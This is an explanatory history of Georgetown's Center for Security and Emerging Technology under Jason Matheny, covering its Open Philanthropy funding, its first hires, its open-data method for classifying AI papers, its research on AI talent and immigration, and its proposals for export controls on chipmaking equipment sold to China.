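# Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology under Jason Matheny, 2019 to 2021

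## Why was CSET founded, and who built it?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, DC. Its staff study what new technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), mean for national and international security, and share their findings with US officials and Congress. CSET started in early 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker that was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Silicon Valley entrepreneur Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology* (Anderson, 2019). CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, from 2015 to 2018.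 He led CSET until he joined the White House in March 2021.

Open Philanthropy awarded the grant in January 2019, and CSET dates its founding to that month. Georgetown publicly announced the center on 28 February. The same day, Muehlhauser (2019), who had investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, confirmed the funding on its behalf in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*.

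### The funder's case

Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the page that records the grant. It expected demands for government action to become more frequent if AI research kept moving quickly. Governments might respond with large funding decisions or with regulation, and either could greatly change the benefits and risks of AI, depending on details that were hard to foresee in 2019. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted policymakers to have good information and advice when they had to decide.

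Open Philanthropy paid for advice rather than a campaign for a particular policy because it didn't know which policies would help. Muehlhauser called this problem "sign uncertainty" in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, a 2020 post. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might raise it by handing the lead to countries with lower safety standards. He gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. The expected gain is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If half of that 60% is instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected gain drops to 10 units, at $100,000 each. Such doubts often put a policy goal below the funder's bar, so it funded research, training and better advice for governments. Muehlhauser named CSET as an example of the last. Berger and Oehlsen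 gave much the same account for the funder in 2025, writing in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that in the early years it set up institutions and built up a supply of trained people because it saw few obvious policies to push.

Open Philanthropy was also concerned about the advice officials were already getting, because it thought people in national security and foreign policy often cared too much about technological superiority and confused it with safety. It took this view from Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy who had written *Technology Roulette* (2018) for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank.

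Danzig accepted that the US military had good reasons to want better technology than its rivals, mainly to deter attacks. But deterrence does not prevent accidents, and he argued that the pursuit of superiority should be expected to make them more likely. New military technologies are complex and opaque, and they interact with one another in unplanned ways. They also spread soon after their invention, often to forces with laxer safety standards and less money for safety. He thought that keeping "humans in the loop" would help little, and less over time. He proposed designing systems with failure in mind, planning for accidents as seriously as for attacks and, hardest of all, working with opponents on shared controls, reporting systems and treaties.

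Open Philanthropy applied this to AI. Some of the worst risks it saw were accidents or "emergent effects", Danzig's term for behaviour that a whole system shows but no single component does. His example was the First World War. Other examples are arms races and first strikes by a country that fears losing its weapons if it waits. Open Philanthropy reasoned that a government focused only on staying ahead could make all of these risks worse, and that good advisers might help it avoid doing so.

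Open Philanthropy cited only Danzig for the claim that officials put too much weight on superiority, and it had paid for outreach about his report. The citation therefore adds little independent evidence, though Danzig's distinction between attacks and accidents is still a good one.

Open Philanthropy called the grant an excellent bet within its "hits-based" approach, in which a funder accepts that many grants will fail in return for a few very large successes. The money was to last five years, an average of $11 million a year. It was Open Philanthropy's largest grant up to then, according to *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an interview with one of CSET's founders.

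### Why Matheny, and what might go wrong

IARPA borrowed its methods from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. IARPA's staff pick a specific problem and then, as Eaves (2017) described it, sign up university laboratories, companies and other institutions to solve it. The teams compete on the same measures of success, and those that fall behind lose their funding.

Matheny joined IARPA in 2009 and worked on forecasting. When he became director in August 2015, his employer, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, credited one of his programs with improving the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts by more than 50% (ODNI, 2015). That figure comes from the notice of his promotion, so it isn't a neutral assessment. His changes to how IARPA chose its projects bear more directly on CSET. Agencies like IARPA ask a standard list of questions about every proposal, such as what is new in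 it and how much it will cost, but none about what an adversary might do with the result. In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023), Matheny described the questions that IARPA added under him: how long a rival state or terrorist group would need to turn the technology into a weapon, whether IARPA would regret having developed it if somebody stole it, whether a foreign intelligence service could mistake the program for something more threatening, and whether the defence could be built first. He thought it prudent to assume at least a 10% chance that a given classified technology would be stolen.

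Matheny's record as a senior intelligence official suited a funder worried about accidents and arms races very well. The rest of his background was unusual for such an official. The organisers of EA Global, an effective altruism conference, introduced Matheny (2016) as a speaker who had worked on existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and co-founded New Harvest, which supports new agricultural biotechnologies. Effective altruists try to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good, and Open Philanthropy believed that Matheny broadly shared that aim. In Washington, he had helped lead the White House's 2016 plan for AI research, and he sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Open Philanthropy had asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking about him and concluded that they respected him. Those conversations were on background,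 so outsiders cannot check them.

Open Philanthropy also recorded its concerns about the grant. The benefits and risks of advanced AI were speculative and poorly understood in 2019, so it might be too early to give useful advice. If CSET succeeded in drawing attention to AI as a security matter, it could also bring on heavy regulation before anyone knew how to regulate well. This is sign uncertainty again, and funders face it even when they fund advice. Open Philanthropy answered that CSET shared its caution and would communicate carefully, but this relied more on trust than on any safeguard.

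Another risk was the grant's reliance on Matheny. His leadership was a substantial part of the case for it, and Open Philanthropy said it would "need to reconsider" its support if he left. He left a little over two years into the five-year grant, though the funder later made another large grant. Open Philanthropy also expected unforeseen difficulties, as with any new organisation. CSET's staff reviewed the page before it went up, so both sides were content to publish its list of risks.

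### Demand in Washington

Matheny gave a more practical reason for the new center in Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*. He said that demand for policy analysis on AI had grown much faster than supply. Policymakers had become steadily more interested over the previous four years, and think tanks had trouble keeping up. He had experienced the shortage himself in government, where he had to decide which technologies the country should develop, which it should prepare for others to have, and which required countermeasures. He usually had less data and analysis than he wanted, sometimes because there was no time, and sometimes because he couldn't reach the right experts or the technologists and analysts worked too far apart. CSET was meant to give his former colleagues the data and analysis he had lacked.

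Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, also put demand first when Wiblin and Harris asked her how the center had got started. (They disclosed that CSET's biggest donor also supported their own organisation, 80,000 Hours.) She said officials have to cover many subjects and struggle to tell good analysis of technical ones like AI from oversimplified cliché. Her other two factors were Matheny, with his knowledge and network, and Georgetown's willingness to host the center. She expected most of CSET's value to come from having the time, which overworked officials seldom have, to find out how things stood and work out specific options, rather than from brilliant new ideas. She also wanted CSET to train people who could both understand machine learning and talk to an undersecretary of defense in that person's own terms, since very few could do both.

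Others were slower to see the need. Toner recalled in *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (Schneider, 2025) that people hearing of a whole organisation for emerging technology and national security had replied, "Like, four people?" Schneider, who hosts the podcast and newsletter ChinaTalk, has a theory that CSET exists only because of Matheny. He thinks funders were not considering the security risks of China's rapid growth in AI, and that it took someone they trusted to persuade them.

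The part about trust fits the record well, since much of Open Philanthropy's case for funding CSET rested on Matheny. The part about China fits less well. In its written case, Open Philanthropy cited accidents, emergent effects and badly informed policy, but did not give rivalry with China as a reason. Yet much of CSET's early work was about China. Toner said in July 2019 that the center had so far concentrated on competition between the US and China because its audience in government was asking about it.

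The funder worried about a single-minded pursuit of superiority, while the officials CSET was to advise wanted to know who was ahead. Matheny planned three streams of research that covered both concerns. The first measured the AI capabilities of different countries, and the second dealt with talent, trade and the protection of information. The third reflected Danzig's concern and included research on how competing nations could avoid technological accidents and strategic miscalculation.

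The two aims need not conflict. A think tank that answers officials' questions will get their attention, and can then correct their mistakes. Toner had just done this before a commission that Congress set up to look for risks in US dealings with China. She told its members that AI was a general-purpose technology whose researchers shared almost everything openly, and that treating it like a rocket to be kept inside US borders would lead the commission to make mistakes. Still, research on who leads in AI can also intensify the race that the funder feared, and nothing in the grant's design ruled that out.

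Open Philanthropy and CSET's founders also focused on different time horizons. Open Philanthropy cared most about "transformative" AI, which it defined as software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. In 2016 it estimated at least a 10% chance of such systems within 20 years. CSET's founders talked about the AI of 2019. Matheny said that current systems were brittle, and that someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of computer science could fool most of them. Asked whether she thought about machines that could reason generally, Toner said it was something to read about at weekends and not part of her day job. But Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy would fund work on immediate problems if the work had a decent chance of improving the long-run outcome, whether or not the people doing it were interested in transformative AI.

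### Georgetown, and AI alone

Georgetown University said it had won the center over several other top-25 universities. Matheny chose it mostly for access. CSET would belong to the Walsh School of Foreign Service, which had well-known security studies programs and many alumni working in policy, and its offices would be beside the Law Center, near the Capitol. He also liked the university's attention to the ethical and social side of technology, which he thought more purely technical schools could miss. For Toner, Georgetown's name mattered a good deal, because a university that everyone in Washington knew gave credibility to an organization whose staff, by her own account, were still figuring out what they were doing. The dean, Joel Hellman, was also keen.

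CSET chose to work only on AI for its first two years, although Matheny had told Eaves in 2017 that biotechnology and cybertechnology concerned him as much as AI did. He said CSET chose AI because it would affect security broadly and because the shortage of analysis was worst there. Toner added that the founders had considered biotechnology but held back because the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University was already doing excellent work on it. Quantum computing and hypersonic weapons also came up as possible subjects. She expected AI to stay relevant but wanted to allow for the possibility that it would fade from view, as she thought blockchain had.

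### The first hires

Matheny recruited heavily from government. Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, had been a program manager at IARPA and then chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security. He came to CSET from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy where he had led work on science analytics. He later succeeded Matheny as director. William Hannas, the lead analyst, had been the main specialist on Chinese science and technology at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, which works from published material. He had also taught Chinese and Korean at Georgetown.

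Three of the others had experience in law or cybersecurity. Jamie Baker had served for 15 years on the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, the last four as chief judge, and had worked at the State Department and the National Security Council. Michael Sulmeyer had directed plans and operations for cyber policy in the office of the Secretary of Defense before running Harvard's Cyber Security Project. Ben Buchanan already taught at Georgetown and had written *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, a 2017 book from Oxford University Press. Tessa Baker, the director of operations, had done research among business leaders for the consultancy Gartner and had advised executives at several federal agencies.

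Of CSET's hires, Toner had the closest tie to its funder, Open Philanthropy. She had been a senior research analyst there, advising policymakers and grantmakers on AI. She then spent nine months in Beijing, where she studied Chinese AI as an affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI and heard about CSET. Open Philanthropy disclosed her earlier job on the grant page, but she was now setting strategy for an organisation that depended on her former employer's money.

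By July 2019 CSET had about 30 people, going by the title of Wiblin and Harris's interview. Analysts ran the research projects, and a separate data science team found and prepared the data for them. In the launch announcement, Georgetown University called its own new center the largest in the United States focused on AI and policy, though the field was young and had few competitors. The staff kept growing. In *CSET*, a 2022 interview with Murdick, Schneider counted nine people on the data team and more than 30 analysts.

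Murdick told Schneider that CSET took no money from governments or companies, and that a "firewall" kept its philanthropic funders out of its research. He said the funders had no editorial control and did not review whom it hired. Schneider was only partly persuaded. He objected that, whatever the rules, a think tank that gets nearly all its money from one funder has a different dynamic from one with many donors.

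CSET found a second large donor in its first year. On 11 November 2019, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation awarded it $2 million over 24 months for a program called CyberAI, led by Buchanan, according to Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*. His team was to study how AI would help attackers and defenders in computer networks, and how faster, more automated operations might cause accidental damage or escalate a conflict. This brought Danzig's worry about accidents into the research plan. Hewlett's grant was worth $1 million a year, compared with $11 million a year from Open Philanthropy.

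## How did CSET use data, and what did it find about AI talent?

Matheny's three streams of research called for different evidence. In a Q&A with Georgetown University, he said he planned to compare countries' strength in AI by measuring investment, publications, data and hardware. The research on talent could use workforce records. The third stream covered accidents, miscalculation and AI's effects on other strategic technologies, where there was far less to count.

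### The bet on open data

CSET had a separate data science team to analyze open sources. Toner told Wiblin and Harris that huge amounts of data on AI were openly available, including papers, investment records, job postings and résumés. She hypothesized that intelligence agencies might have overlooked these data because they were open. Matheny also planned to use patents. CSET hoped to find trends that others had missed by combining these records.

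CSET translated Chinese policy papers and technical writing into English and published the translations, so that officials who couldn't read Chinese could check the contents themselves. In 2020 it launched Foretell, a website that pooled many people's forecasts on technology and security, much as Matheny's programs at IARPA had done for geopolitics.

Open data works well for studying AI because researchers in the field publish nearly everything. But to work out which country publishes the most AI research, analysts first have to decide which papers are about AI.

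### Which papers count as AI research?

The usual method, a list of keywords, works poorly because AI researchers disagree about what AI is and their vocabulary changes quickly. The scientific publisher Elsevier had narrowed 800,000 candidate terms to 797 for its own study, but the outside experts it consulted could not agree on a common set.

In *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (2020), CSET researchers Dunham, Melot and Murdick defined AI research using the subject labels on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before a journal publishes them. Scientists choose one or more labels for each paper, and editors review the choices. A paper counted as AI research if it had any of six labels: artificial intelligence, natural language processing, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems or robotics. Of the 1,060,321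 papers posted from 2010 through 2019, 107,380 had at least one of these. The definition stays current as researchers label new work, and analysts who disagree with it can add or drop a label and see how much the results change.

The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the labels. SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, turned each title and abstract into numbers, and the classifier learned from 80% of the arXiv papers which numbers went with the six labels. The researchers kept another 10% for the final test, which measured precision (the share of flagged papers that really had an AI label) and recall (the share of papers with an AI label that the classifier found). The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

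| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's list of 100 keywords | 76% | 43% | 0.55 |
| CSET's adaptation of Elsevier's method | 74% | 49% | 0.59 |
| SciBERT classifier, any of the six labels | 83% | 85% | 0.84 |

The classifier improved mostly on recall, missing 15 of every 100 AI papers where the keyword list missed 57. The keyword list also performed best on papers from 2019, the year CSET's staff wrote it, and steadily worse on older ones, so anyone using it to measure growth could mistake a change in vocabulary for growth in research. The classifier partly shares this problem because it was also weaker on older papers, mainly because it had fewer of them to learn from.

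Dunham and colleagues also trained classifiers for individual subjects. These did well on natural language processing (F1 of 0.86) and computer vision (0.84), but the one for machine learning, the largest of the six subjects, found fewer than half of the papers with that label.

CSET ultimately wanted to classify papers in Web of Science, a much broader database with 26.7 million publications from the same decade. Those papers have no arXiv labels, so the researchers couldn't measure accuracy and instead checked whether the results were plausible. The model for identifying artificial intelligence papers flagged 96% of the articles in the *Journal of AI Research*, and the model for language processing flagged 98% to 99% of the papers from three conferences in that field. These are easy cases, so they don't tell us much about how the models would classify a paper on crop yields that uses a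 neural network. Dunham and colleagues acknowledged that arXiv has little on agriculture or medicine, so their method could miss much of AI's practical use.

The 83% precision may not hold in a broader database either. About one arXiv paper in ten has an AI label, so in 1,000 papers the classifier finds 85 of the 100 on AI and wrongly flags about 17 of the other 900. If a broader database had only 20 AI papers in every 1,000, a classifier with the same error rates would find 17 of them and wrongly flag about 19 others, so more than half of the papers it flagged would not be about AI. Dunham and colleagues expected AI papers to be rarer in Web of Science. They left out fields that overlap little with arXiv, which should reduce the problem.

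The method remained in use. CSET's *Creating a Map of Science* describes how the center later applied it to a merged collection that included a large Chinese database. In *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) trained new classifiers for AI, cybersecurity and chip design.

### Do foreign graduates stay?

One of CSET's first large projects was on AI talent. *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold, 2019) compiled existing statistics. Among computer scientists working in the US, 59% of those with PhDs and 51% of those with master's degrees were born abroad. About 75% of the foreign students who earned PhDs in computer science and engineering stayed in the US for at least ten years. Around 85% of Indian and Chinese graduates stayed that long, but only 60% to 70% of those from allied countries did. CSET published the report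 in September 2019, but it had already given a version dated March to the National Security Commission on AI, on which Matheny sat.

The larger study, *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, came out in December. CSET collected the career histories of 2,000 people who had recently earned AI PhDs at US universities. Zwetsloot and his co-authors also analysed several surveys and 43,000 immigration records of AI professionals. They found that around 90% of international graduates took a job in the US after their degree and more than 80% stayed for at least five years. The stay rate was above 90% for graduates from Taiwan, India, Iran and China, and around 75% for Europeans. Of the few who left, less than 20% went to China.

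US universities produced about 3,000 international AI PhD graduates a year. If fewer than a fifth left the US within five years, and fewer than a fifth of those went to China, then fewer than 120 people from each year's class moved there.

Many officials believed that most Chinese students went home after their studies. In Good Authority's *Is the U.S. losing top tech talent and global competitiveness?*, Zwetsloot pointed to a 2018 report by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which wrongly stated that "nearly all" Chinese graduate students in science and engineering did so. Others relied on figures from China's education ministry, in which eight students returned in 2018 for every ten who went abroad, up from one in ten in the early 2000s. But the ministry counted Chinese students in every country, at every level and in every subject. Zwetsloot found that about 90% of the AI PhDs who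 graduated in 2018 stayed in the US to work, much the same as in 2014. CSET's founders had hoped to correct this kind of mistake. The correction mattered because a government that believes nearly all of these students leave has a reason to stop admitting them.

Foreign graduates stayed in the United States mainly for professional reasons. Immigration difficulties and cultural factors were the main things that drove people away. Visa rules also affected where those who stayed could work. Among graduates who went into the private sector, more than 40% of Americans joined small companies, compared with less than 20% of foreigners. CSET attributed this gap to start-ups' difficulty in paying for visa applications and waiting for the results.

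For *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (2020), Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot followed up by surveying PhDs from leading AI programs. According to CSET's summary, those working abroad thought they might well move countries again. Only 254 people responded, about 11% of those invited, so this is weak evidence at best.

Although many graduates stayed, CSET argued for changing the law because immigration obstacles had grown for two decades while other countries were recruiting harder. Axios' *A threat to American AI talent* (2019) quoted the study's warning that even a temporary rise in other countries' appeal could have "long-term and potentially irreversible consequences". The warning is reasonable as a precaution, but it was a forecast rather than a finding. Two decades of worsening obstacles had not yet produced a visible fall in stay rates, which suggests that graduates will tolerate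 considerable difficulty to stay.

### Visas, with and without Congress

Wiblin asked Toner about the economist Tyler Cowen's argument that the US government couldn't be taking AI very seriously, since it had done nothing to let in more AI researchers. Toner agreed that, politics aside, immigration was the "no-brainer". But a specialist had told her that any immigration bill, however small, would grow into comprehensive reform, which nobody wanted to take on. CSET therefore looked for changes that federal agencies could make on their own.

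*Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector* (Arnold, Heston and colleagues, 2019) described how foreign graduates could stay and work in the United States. After a science or engineering degree, a foreign student could work for up to three years under a program called Optional Practical Training (OPT). To stay longer, most needed an H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers. Congress allowed companies only 85,000 new H-1Bs a year, so the government held a lottery, and one large technology employer reported winning 50% to 60% of the time. OPT gave a graduate up to three chances in the lottery.

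Permanent residence, or a "green card", was harder still to get. The government could issue about 140,000 employment-based cards a year, and spouses and children took more than half of those in the main categories. No country's citizens could receive more than 7% of the year's employment and family cards. Indians therefore faced the worst queue. CSET cited a study that put the wait for an Indian with an AI PhD at around 50 years.

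| Obstacle in 2019 | What agencies could do alone | What Congress could do |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on H-1B visas and green cards | Widen the test for "extraordinary ability", which opens uncapped O-1 visas; let AI workers apply for green cards without an employer | Exempt AI specialists, raise the caps, or end the 7% limit |
| No visa for company founders | Carry out a 2016 rule admitting some founders temporarily | Create a visa for them |
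| Reliance on OPT | Drop plans to restrict it and defend it in court | Write it into law |
| Slow, unpredictable decisions | Defer to earlier approvals again; drop interviews for low-risk cases | Hold hearings and override bad rules |

Agencies could make real but modest improvements without Congress. Arnold and colleagues conceded that letting AI workers apply without an employer would have a limited effect because the caps would remain. No agency could shorten a 50-year queue by much. Many of the researchers' proposals also required the Trump administration to abandon policies it had just adopted or proposed, and they saw no sign that it would.

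They also opposed broad security screening of foreign students. They considered illicit technology transfer a serious threat but thought rules aimed at whole nationalities or fields of study were too blunt. They recommended better cybersecurity, investigations and prosecutions instead. Because CSET relied on open data and many security measures are secret, Arnold and colleagues could not establish whether screening worked. They could show only that there was little public evidence that it did and that it clearly harmed the AI sector.

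CSET had weaker evidence for its claim that foreign workers did not displace Americans than for its stay rates. In *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce*, Zwetsloot and colleagues supported the claim with interviews in which executives said they would hire both a qualified American and a qualified foreigner. Employers benefit from a larger supply of workers, so they are not neutral sources. High salaries and rapid growth in job postings were better evidence that AI skills were scarce.

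### What the data could not show

The stay rates covered PhDs, who made up only 5% of international graduates in AI. Master's graduates made up 79%, and Zwetsloot acknowledged that no source tracked whether they stayed. His hard data for PhDs also ended after five years. Recent graduates might have been taking American jobs at the usual rate while planning to leave sooner, and no survey covered those plans.

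LinkedIn has relatively few users in China, so counts based on it understate Chinese talent. If career histories gathered online have the same gap, graduates who return to China are the hardest to find, and the estimated stay rate is too high. Government surveys offer only a partial check. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) noted that the main survey of past PhD graduates samples fewer of those living abroad and gets fewer replies from them, so both sources could overstate the stay rate.

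Estimates of the whole AI workforce were worse. In 2019, Zwetsloot and colleagues found worldwide estimates of 22,000, 300,000 and more than 700,000 people, which differed mostly because of who counted as an expert. They found no credible estimate for China. The National Security Policy Center (2026) observed that several international rankings still rely on the AI skills people list on LinkedIn, and that the usefulness of any list of AI skills will change with the technology.

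Publication data has a different limitation, because companies can do research without publishing it. According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The U.S. AI Industry’s Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing*, in 2020 five companies had 27% more researchers with machine learning skills than a year earlier, while the industry's AI publications had not increased.

### Did the findings last?

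The best later test of CSET's claim that there was no exodus is by Shvadron and colleagues. They matched dissertations from 1980 to 2019 with the graduates' later papers and used the institutions named on those papers to track where the graduates worked, rather than relying on career sites or surveys. About 10% of US-trained science and engineering PhDs had left the country within five years and about 25% within 15. For AI, the 15-year figure was between 20% and 30%. The share leaving had been broadly stable for decades, which supports CSET's claim.

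These percentages include Americans, who seldom leave. Shvadron and colleagues calculated that the number of graduates who had left equaled about a quarter of the number of foreign graduates after five years, and about half after 15. Those would be the leave rates for foreign graduates if no Americans left, but some do, so the true rates are lower. Even so, they make CSET's expectation that stay rates would remain high beyond five years much less plausible. Shvadron's study has its own bias, since it follows only people who keep publishing, and around 60% of the AI PhDs in CSET's study went to work for companies.

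Shvadron and colleagues also found that the United States keeps some of the benefit of a scientist's work after the scientist leaves. American patent holders made about 70% of the world's patent citations to these scientists' research from before they left, and about 50% of the citations to what they published afterwards.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 Chinese-born researchers who were working at US institutions in 2019 and had papers that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. This is close to CSET's figure, even though the period included visa trouble, espionage cases and a pandemic. But a few departures can matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes some of the world's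 best open models.

Some dispute that the US is keeping its AI talent. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* reported a claim by the data vendor Zeki that, by 2025, as many top AI workers were leaving the country as were arriving. I give this claim less weight than the two studies above, which explain how they counted.

 

Unlike stay rates, the net figure reflects how many people come in the first place. Sheehan and Zhuang reported that the share of leading researchers working at US institutions fell from 59% to 42% between the 2019 and 2022 NeurIPS conferences, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%. More Chinese researchers were staying in China. CSET had noticed early signs of this in 2019, when more American universities reported that foreign students were turning down their offers and choosing to study at home or in a third country.

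According to the National Academies, in 2025 the federal government cancelled student visas en masse, tried to stop Harvard from enrolling international students and announced that it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students. CSET had recommended faster green cards in 2019, but they were still only a proposal in December 2025, when ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates* called for them again.

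*Brain Freeze* (Clemens, Neufeld and Nice, 2025) considers what would happen if the number of foreign science and engineering graduates fell by a third and stayed there. Applied to CSET's figures, a fall of that size would cut the number of international AI PhD graduates from 3,000 to 2,000 a year. If 80% stayed, the US would keep 1,600 a year instead of 2,400. Even if all 2,000 stayed, the US would still keep fewer than 2,400.

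## What did CSET find about China's dependence on foreign chip equipment?

Between December 2019 and January 2021, CSET's Saif Khan and several colleagues argued that China could not make advanced AI chips without machines from a few foreign companies. They wanted the United States and its allies to stop selling China those machines.

An AI chip is a computer chip specialised for training or running AI models. Chipmakers label each generation of their technology, or "node", in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer nodes. Each new node fits about twice as many transistors into the same area.

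*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) described how a factory builds a chip in layers. In a step called photolithography, the factory coats a silicon disc with a light-sensitive chemical, then shines light through a plate that carries the circuit pattern. The light dissolves parts of the coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the material below. The factory may repeat this for dozens of layers. Light of a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. Argon fluoride (ArF) machines use 193 nm light, and "immersion" versions print finer patterns by passing that light through a thin layer of water. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light.

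### The argument of December 2019

Khan first made the case in a short brief, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019). He wrote that training a leading AI system could cost tens of millions of dollars even on AI chips, and orders of magnitude more on less specialised ones. The best AI chips were typically made at 16 nm or below, and factories needed EUV or ArF immersion lithography machines to mass-produce them. Only the Dutch company ASML sold EUV machines, at more than $100 million each. ASML also dominated sales of immersion machines, where its only competitor was Nikon of Japan.

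| Machine | Most advanced node | Sellers in 2019 | China's own capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 5 nm | ASML | None |
| ArF immersion | 7 nm | ASML, Nikon | A 28 nm machine in development |
| ArF dry | 65 nm | ASML, Nikon, SMEE of Shanghai | A 90 nm machine, not in use for mass production |

The Dutch and Japanese governments could therefore block new advanced factories in China with export controls, which ban foreign sales of listed products or require a licence for them. The United States sold no such machines, but its companies led in other equipment that factories need, such as tools that deposit, etch and inspect each layer. Applied Materials had 18.8% of the world market for chipmaking equipment, Lam Research 16.8% and KLA 6.4%. ASML had 17.6%, Tokyo Electron 16.7% and Nikon about 2%. The six companies together held 78%, and their three countries held more than 90%.

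SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had reached 14 nm with imported machines. Khan concluded that without foreign equipment, China's factories would eventually fall back to 90 nm at best. Machines already in China would keep working for years, which would delay the decline. The 90 nm figure assumes a wide embargo. If China lost only EUV and immersion machines, it could still buy dry ones that reach 65 nm.

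### What to restrict and what to keep selling

*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020), published by the Brookings Institution in April 2020, added an economic argument. A state-of-the-art factory cost more than $10 billion, so the world could support very few. Khan and Flynn counted 94 companies with existing or planned capacity at 180 nm or below, but only three at 5 nm. Chinese companies had 15.2% of the world's chipmaking capacity, or 3% when more advanced production was given greater weight. With controls, those shares would fall to 10.6% and 0.2%. These projections assume that the controls succeed and China loses all its capacity at 45 nm and below, so they don't measure how likely success was.

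Khan and Flynn wanted China to still be able to buy finished chips for peaceful commercial use. Chinese companies that could buy good foreign chips would have less reason to switch to domestic ones. If China still depended on imports, the United States, Taiwan and South Korea could refuse chips to its military and surveillance agencies while supplying everyone else.

*U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020) then examined the existing rules and found them weak. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China more than doubled from 2014 to 2019. In 2018, companies filed only seven licence applications for such exports, and officials approved them all.

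An endnote also corrected both earlier papers, which had said that existing controls covered photolithography machines able to print features of 45 nm or less, and that governments simply granted too many licences. The rule defined a machine's finest feature as its wavelength × 0.35 ÷ its numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the lens can gather. For the best immersion machines this gave 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or 50 nm, so the rule did not cover them, even though factories could use them to make 7 nm chips. Governments would therefore have to write new controls as well as refuse licences.

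The same survey described how quickly a cut-off could work. In 2018 the US government banned exports to Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chipmaker it accused of stealing trade secrets. Applied Materials' staff left Jinhua's new $6 billion plant on the day of the ban, and engineers from two other American suppliers and ASML soon followed. Jinhua halted operations in 2019.

Khan set out the full policy in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* in January 2021 (Khan, 2021). He wanted governments to refuse licences by default for EUV and immersion machines, some advanced materials, and the software that factories need. Of the several cut-offs he compared, stopping China at 45 nm was the boldest, because a chip made just outside that limit would cost about 25 times as much as an equivalent one at 5 nm. But China already had many factories at 45 nm, and Khan thought a limit of 28 nm or 16 nm would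 work for longer. If the Dutch would not join, the United States and Japan could restrict other kinds of equipment instead.

Khan was much more cautious about chips. Chinese companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while China's government gave its own industry about $15 billion in subsidies. Broad controls on chips could severely and irreparably harm the US industry. Khan therefore proposed limiting them to China's military, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and similar buyers. He also proposed checks on large purchases of cloud computing so that those buyers could not rent the chips instead.

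He also insisted that supplier countries act together. The United States could do little alone if its allies filled the orders it refused. Khan and colleagues estimated that American companies contributed 39% of the value in the world's chip supply chain, companies in allied countries another 53% and Chinese companies 6%.

### The costs

In 2019, Khan named three drawbacks of export controls: lost sales, companies moving abroad to escape the rules, and retaliation by China. Applied Materials earned 30% of its revenue in China and ASML 15%. Khan and Flynn argued that global demand for chips does not depend on where they are made, so equipment makers would lose sales for a while and then sell to new factories elsewhere. Khan later suggested compensating them with research funding equal to their lost gross margin, which is revenue minus the cost of goods sold.

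ASML's recent results fit the argument about sales. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 20% in 2026, yet in July 2026 the company raised its revenue forecast for the year to between €43 billion and €45 billion. The AI boom probably explains much of that increase, so the results don't show that sales would have recovered in an ordinary market.

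Khan's example of relocation was American satellite makers, some of which had moved operations abroad because of export controls. A 2022 CSET follow-up found that Applied Materials already did half its manufacturing in Singapore. But American toolmakers had mostly gone abroad for older reasons, such as being near their Asian customers.

Khan noted that China supplied 80% of US rare earth imports and half of US gallium imports, but he thought it was unlikely to retaliate drastically because doing so would drive supply chains out of China. He was too optimistic about gallium, since China began requiring export licences for it in 2023.

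### Would controls speed up China's own industry?

A country that cannot buy a technology has more reason to build it. In one example from Khan's 2020 survey, the US government stopped sales of Intel processors to several Chinese supercomputing centres in 2015. Chinese engineers used a domestic chip instead, and their supercomputer was the world's most powerful from 2016 to 2018. Khan wrote that the ban had "backfired".

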